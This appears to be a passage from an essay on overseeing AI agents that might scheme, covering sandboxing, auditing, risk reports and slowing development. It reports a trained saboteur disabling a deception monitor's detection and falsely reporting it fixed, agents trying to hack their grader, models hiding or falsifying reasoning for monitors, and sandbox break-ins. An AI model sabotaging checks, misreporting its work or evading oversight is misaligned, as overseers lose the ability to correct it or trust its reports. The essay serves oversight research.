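If an AI checker might scheme, the reviewer has the same doubts about it as about the agent it checks. How serious those doubts are depends on whether the system is better at the task than its checkers and whether it is honest. This gives four cases, and how much the reviewer can rely on a passed check differs in each.

### Four kinds of system

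An honest system that is less capable than its checkers is the easiest to oversee. The developer with the billing software can follow what such an agent does. The agent doesn't try to put its mistakes where she won't look, so a random sample gives her a fair idea of how common the visible ones are. She will still miss some because she is tired or they are rare. Besides checking, she mainly needs a way to undo the mistakes she misses.

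If an agent is less capable but deceptive, a reviewer could understand any output she studied closely, but the agent can make the harmful ones look too dull to study. Random audits will probably expose frequent misbehaviour but won't prevent a single well-timed deletion. The reviewer also has to limit what the agent can reach, check every irreversible action beforehand, and look for evidence of the agent's aims outside its ordinary work.

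An honest agent that is more capable than its human reviewer can be wrong in ways she can't see. She can still confirm anything that has a reliable test, such as a formal proof of an agreed statement. But her approval of its report on why customers abandon a payment shows little more than that she found no fault. If she has grounds for thinking the agent honest, she can ask how sure it is and take the answer as its best estimate. She also needs a record of how often its judgements proved right once the results came in.

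If a system is deceptive and more capable than its reviewer, the reviewer can rely only on checks that work regardless of the system's goals. Any other evidence may be staged, including the system's answers to questions and its behaviour in tests. Restricting its access helps until it finds a way around the restrictions. The surest protection is not to build or use such a system, which means limiting capability until there is better evidence of honesty.

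The developer usually doesn't know which of these systems she has. Checking outputs can't establish that a capable system is honest, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capability is getting harder to measure too, so it makes sense to start with protections that help in several cases.

### Undoing what the check missed

A backup restores a deleted database whether the agent deleted it through carelessness or malice, provided the agent can't reach the backup. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a developer approved the same share, and every command she approved destroyed data, a backup that works 99 times in 100 would limit permanent damage to less than 1% of the dangerous commands. Without the backup, she would have to catch more than 99% of them to get the same result.

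*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) recommends several measures of this kind. *Sandboxing* confines an agent to a controlled environment so that its mistakes stay there. *Least privilege* gives an agent only the access its task requires, and *interruptibility* lets people stop it partway through. The developer could let her agent delete branches on her own machine but not on the server, and have the server keep deleted files for a month.

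Some harm can't be reversed, however. Nobody can take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger, though the company can change the password if it finds out in time. The customer study doesn't touch any files, but it may lead the company to close a payment option and lose customers who never return. Strict limits also make agents less useful, since an agent can't repair the customer database without access to it.

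The limits on agents can also fail. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed by September 2026, the models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that a single outside partner had built all the exercises. A company that runs a thousand agents in copies of one sandbox has the same problem as a safety assessment with a shared flaw, because one configuration error can open every copy. Somebody has to test the sandbox, ideally by trying to break out of it.

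Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also rates these protections as stronger for some models than for others. It rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment behind it is known or appears only in some contexts. If the misalignment is unknown and affects all of a model's behaviour, the rating is only "somewhat likely". A company that relies on containment therefore still has a reason to find out whether its model is misaligned and how widely.

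### Auditing the model

An audit puts a model in situations the auditor chooses, including ones too dangerous or too rare to wait for in real work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. An AI auditing agent then held about 2,100 test conversations, starting from about 700 instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

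He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitors other AI systems for signs of deception. The saboteur made the program's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the program was fixed.

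The AI agent alone exposed only one of the three. It usually flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but it lost those findings when it averaged scores and summarised across thousands of conversations. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. So the audit still depended on a person judging single outputs, with an AI choosing which ones to read. The agent would have succeeded alone if the two innocent models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than either.

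Three saboteurs are a small sample. If an auditor catches a share $c$ of models like these, the chance of catching all three is $c^3$, which is below 5% when $c$ is below about 37%. Catching all three therefore rules out a catch rate under about 37% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 50%. The auditor was also an experienced member of Anthropic's staff, and the saboteurs were easier to find because they misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to the company.

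More importantly, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. In another conversation, an employee who lacked the authority ordered a saboteur to release a model outside the company. It refused, as a safe model should, but its reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotage and the possibility that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom later. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would have approved of it. The reasoning exposed the goal in this case, but a more careful schemer might not write such things down.

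The audit is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would notice a Claude model that sabotaged its work openly, but little evidence that it would notice one that concealed its aims. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on one of METR's investigations of AI misbehaviour, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it.

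### When low risk depends on limited ability

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The year before, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had rated the risk very low in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) at METR assessed the newer conclusion in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

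The review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but didn't remove anything. Some examples in the internal version gave the reviewers a worse impression of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did.

Their reason for agreeing matters because it can expire. The risk of a catastrophe is roughly a product of three probabilities:

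$$R = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries, if able}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail, if it tries}).$$

For illustration, chances of 1%, 10% and 50% multiply to a risk of 0.05%. If the chance that the model can cause a catastrophe rises from 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high, even though the model is no less honest and the safeguards are no worse. The real increase would probably be larger, since a more capable model is also better at getting past safeguards. A low rating based on good evidence of honesty would last longer, though new training could undo that too.

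These judgements may not last long. The report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October. METR currently estimates that time horizons almost double in that time. Time horizons don't measure the ability to cause a catastrophe, and that ability could grow more slowly or in jumps. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes with scale among its report's limitations. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

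The companies' internal models may be far more capable than those the reviewers considered. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The models had reportedly proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, which would undermine audits like the one that caught the three saboteurs. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

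OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when doing so is against its own interests.

The sources are anonymous and the article gives few details of the tests, so outsiders can't judge how bad the problem is. But Anthropic is right about internal models. If a company keeps a model for its own research, its staff still have to check the model's work, and some of that work shapes the next model. One of these unreleased models produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the model, but they can't check its advice on how to train its successor that way.

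### Slowing down

If checks and low-risk judgements are reliable only while systems are not too far ahead of their overseers, one remedy is to stop the gap from growing. Let $a$ be the monthly growth in the system's ability, $b$ the growth in what overseers can handle with their tools, and $G$ how much further the gap can widen before checks stop working. The time left is

$$T = \frac{G}{a-b}.$$

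If $G$ is 80 points on some scale, the system's growth $a$ is 20 points a month and oversight's progress $b$ is 12, there are 10 months left. Slowing the system's growth by a fifth, to 16 points a month, doubles that to 20 months, and slowing it to 12 stops the gap from widening. Raising $b$ from 12 to 16 also gives 20 months. No one has measured these quantities, but the example shows why a modest slowdown can add a lot of time if oversight is nearly keeping up, and very little if it is far behind.

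In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

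He proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, as some bank supervisors get. He says Anthropic will do so whether or not others follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, contains a more specific promise. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced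 its own slowdown in August.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than just slow down. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI self-improvement takes off, and a 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks in total. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and by roughly half to three quarters in 60 to 90 days. Even these figures overstate how much a wait would slow progress, because people and older models can continue the research in the meantime.

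Slowing down could also lead to more deaths, since Amodei himself expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Competition makes slowing down harder still, because a company that does it alone may lose customers and, with them, its influence over the industry. Amodei gives a version of this argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier, in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He was responding in part to the complaint that the company had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, a change he defended as necessary for flexibility. The argument about competition may be right, but a company could use it to justify nearly any speed as long as a competitor is close behind.

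In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race. Laws would partly meet this objection, but Cotra doubts that there is enough to enforce yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Outside evaluators may also see more than they can publish, as METR did when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bengio and colleagues, models that anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a limit on a few leading companies wouldn't hold capability back for long unless it covered those models too.

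### Trust for some tasks

A company that can neither check everything nor wait for proof that an agent is honest can still give it *partial trust*. This means letting the agent do a particular kind of task without checking every output, up to a set amount of harm and for as long as the evidence remains good. People keep auditing a sample of the work. Full trust is a judgement about the system itself, so it also extends to tasks the system has never done before.

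How long a record should be depends on what an error would cost. By the rule of three, $n$ clean checks by a reviewer with catch rate $c$ put the failure rate below about $3/(nc)$. If the agent then does $N$ unchecked tasks a month, each failure costs $D$, and the company accepts an average loss of $B$ a month, it needs

$$n \ge \frac{3ND}{cB}.$$

Suppose an agent converts 1,000 invoices a month, and each bad one costs $20 to fix. If the reviewer catches half of the bad ones and the company accepts a loss of $200 a month, 600 checks that find no errors are enough to justify trusting the agent, and she could finish those within weeks. Suppose another agent runs ten commands a month, each of which could destroy a customer database worth $500,000. With the same reviewer and accepted loss, the company would need 150,000 clean checks, which would take 1,250 years. A track record can't justify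 trust for tasks like this, so the company has to make the harm reversible or check every command.

The record is weaker evidence about a new version of the model, and a deceptive agent could behave well while waiting for a better opportunity to do harm. The limit on harm therefore matters more than the record. If the agent's permissions limit the loss from any invoice error to $20, the agent has no better opportunity to wait for within that task. The permissions also have to limit the total loss, since an agent could make thousands of small errors at once.

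Withdrawing trust requires some continued checking. If the company audits one invoice in 20 and still catches half of the bad ones it sees, it will catch about one in every 40 bad invoices on average. At $20 each, those 40 cost $800. After catching one, the company can go back to checking every invoice until it knows what went wrong, provided its staff have kept the skill. The UK AI Security Institute has similarly stopped allowing internet access as standard in its tests of cyber abilities, as Anthropic notes in its report on the fake accounts that Mythos 5 created.

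### How long people should keep checking

Carlsmith sees human evaluation as a stage before what he calls hand-off, when people no longer contribute meaningfully to making AI-run alignment research safe or good. Until then, people could read the research as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. He hopes that by hand-off, AI-run experiments will have produced better ways to detect scheming and see inside models, which people could rely on when they can no longer judge the work itself. Leike's plan to train assistants level by level has a similar purpose. Both approaches need enough time. Carlsmith thinks that if AI speeds up capability research while safety still depends on slow, scarce humans, disaster is likely unless developers hold back.

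Others want people to keep overseeing AI indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues include human oversight among their ten principles for managing AI agents, alongside limits on access. Drexler's arrangement of competing AI systems also leaves the choice between plans to people. This makes sense even if the systems become both honest and superhuman, because people still have to decide what they want. But Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to understand that oversight. People could then keep their formal role while losing the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

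A third group thinks checking gives false comfort. Yudkowsky believes that no output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world. A researcher quoted by Mills expects that once models are smarter than people, they will be able to trick us and many of today's methods will stop working. If that is right, years of successful checks on weaker systems could do harm by encouraging companies to build a system that defeats the checks. This argument is much stronger against relying on checks for future systems than against using them now, when they still expose a good deal of misbehaviour.

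Better experiments could narrow the disagreement between Carlsmith and the pessimists. Treutlein and colleagues suggest repeating their audit with models that hide their aims, recognise tests and sabotage only subtly. If auditors kept catching such models as they became more capable, people would have evidence of honesty to rely on when they could no longer judge the outputs. If auditors began to miss them, assurance of safety would again depend on the models being too weak to do great harm, and the case for slowing down or stopping would be much stronger.
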